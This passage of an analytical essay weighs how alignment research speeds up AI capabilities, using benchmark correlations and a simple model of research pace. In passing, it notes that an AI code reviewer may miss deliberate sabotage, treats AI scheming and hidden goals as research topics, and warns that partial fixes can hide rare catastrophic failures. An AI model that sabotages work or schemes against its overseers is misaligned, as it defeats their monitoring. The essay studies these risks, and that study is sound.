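The models in that study are now more than two years old, and later results are less clear-cut. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One test asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The test's main score had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that models correctly judged safe had a correlation of only 0.16. Whether the test counts as "mostly capabilities" therefore depends on which number is reported. The main score is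 also a poor measure, since a program that always answers "unsafe" scores higher than five of the 21 models.

Wang and colleagues also found that small samples can be misleading. The correlation they later put at 0.16 was 0.85 with their first nine models. Two of the safety tests seemed to conflict across seven models but were unrelated across 18. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, several from the same families, so their strongest correlations are probably real but the moderate ones could be far off.

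Safety also doesn't seem to be a single quantity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, tests of the same capability ranked models similarly, but different tests of refusal often disagreed, as did different tests of bias. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and needed three separate abilities to explain the results. One was mainly how strictly a model refuses requests, and it was almost unrelated to the ability behind a test of common misconceptions. An average σ or τ for all of alignment therefore combines problems that capabilities researchers are solving anyway with others they are making worse.

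### Oversight and interpretability

Research on overseeing AI systems has some of the clearest benefits for other AI work, because companies need the same methods to train models on tasks people can't easily check. Ren and colleagues observed in 2024 that researchers were increasingly using the term "scalable oversight" for methods that improve mathematical performance by giving feedback on each step.

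Anthropic's use of Claude to review the company's code is a more recent example. Many oversight researchers hope to build this kind of tool, an AI reviewer that catches faults in another AI's code. Claude's reviews also eased a bottleneck in all of Anthropic's other work, including capabilities research. They benefit safety, but a reviewer that finds accidental mistakes may not find deliberate sabotage. The commercial benefit doesn't depend on finding sabotage.

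Anthropic's 2026 trial of weak supervisors is another mixed case. A method that lets a strong model learn well from a weaker model's imperfect answers could also let companies train better models on cheaper data. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's commercial models, so any spillover from this result is small so far.

The evidence is thinner for interpretability, which Ren and colleagues left out because it had no well-established benchmarks. In principle, understanding why a model makes a certain mistake can help someone correct dangerous behaviour or build a better product. It is unclear how often interpretability has improved products, and companies have little reason to publish the cases where it has. Work on finding hidden goals looks less useful for products than work on why a model makes arithmetic errors, though both may use the same tools.

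### When an outward spillover does harm

An outward spillover is nearly harmless if it speeds up by a few days something companies were about to do anyway. Christiano argues that some spillovers are even beneficial. If safety researchers hold back methods that make AI more useful, people will underestimate what the underlying models can do, and progress will be more sudden when they find out. He would prefer that training the first transformative system already cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because that leaves less room for a sudden rise in spending. He also expects most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers have nearly dangerous systems to study.

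The argument about sudden progress is plausible, but it holds only if the later catch-up cancels most of the delay. One reader objected that people could use the delay to decide not to rush ahead. Another worry is that a successful product attracts new competitors and makes regulation harder, and that these effects persist even if the technology would have arrived anyway.

The size of the spillover matters most for readiness when alignment and dangerous AI are expected at about the same time. In the earlier case, alignment needs 5.2 more years and dangerous AI is five years away. With no spillovers and a λ of 0.5, a hundred new alignment researchers cut the 5.2 years to 4.96, just in time. But if their average τ is above 8.5, they also speed up dangerous AI enough that it arrives before alignment is finished. This happens even if τ is below the break-even value, which is 50 here, so that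 the relative pace of the two fields improves. It also leaves less time to prepare laws, computer security and international agreements, which more alignment researchers do little to speed up.

Alignment work can also do harm by making dangerous systems look safe. A household robot that occasionally injures a child is impossible to sell, so its makers have to fix the problem. If alignment researchers fix the visible failures of an AI system but leave a rarer, catastrophic one, companies may deploy a system they would otherwise have kept in the laboratory. The severity of this harm depends on how AI systems fail. If failures worsen gradually as systems grow more capable, every partial solution reduces the damage, and the remaining problems give some warning. If systems behave well until they can do great harm, partial solutions mostly remove the warning.

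Christiano doubts that leaving superficial problems unsolved would force companies to find deeper solutions. He argues that they would use one of the many cruder fixes instead, and that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study the raw behaviour. His argument seems right for RLHF, but it is less reassuring for a method that companies could not replace with something cruder.

### The kind of work and the number of people

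These differences can easily outweigh differences in headcount. If σ is 0.02 and λ is 1, a newcomer whose work has no by-products speeds up alignment by 0.05 percent and capabilities not at all. A newcomer with a τ of 20 speeds up alignment by the same amount but also speeds up capabilities by 0.04 percent, so alignment gains only 0.01 percent on capabilities. Five newcomers of the second kind therefore change the relative pace as much as one of the first.

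Inward spillovers vary by topic in the same way. Suppose two alignment topics have 100 dedicated researchers each, and capabilities researchers do the work of another 900 on the first but none on the second. One more person speeds up the first topic by 0.1 percent and the second by 1 percent. Keeping chatbots from embarrassing their makers is probably like the first topic, since companies lose money when they fail at it. Studying scheming is probably more like the second, at least until scheming starts to cost companies money.

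The topic furthest from any product isn't necessarily the best choice for everyone. Companies neglect some problems because nobody can tell whether a proposed solution works, which also makes it hard for alignment researchers to build on one another's results. If λ is 1 in the first topic and 0.1 in the second, the tenfold advantage of the second disappears. The second topic still has a lower τ, but that matters very little for someone with a τ well below 1 in either topic.
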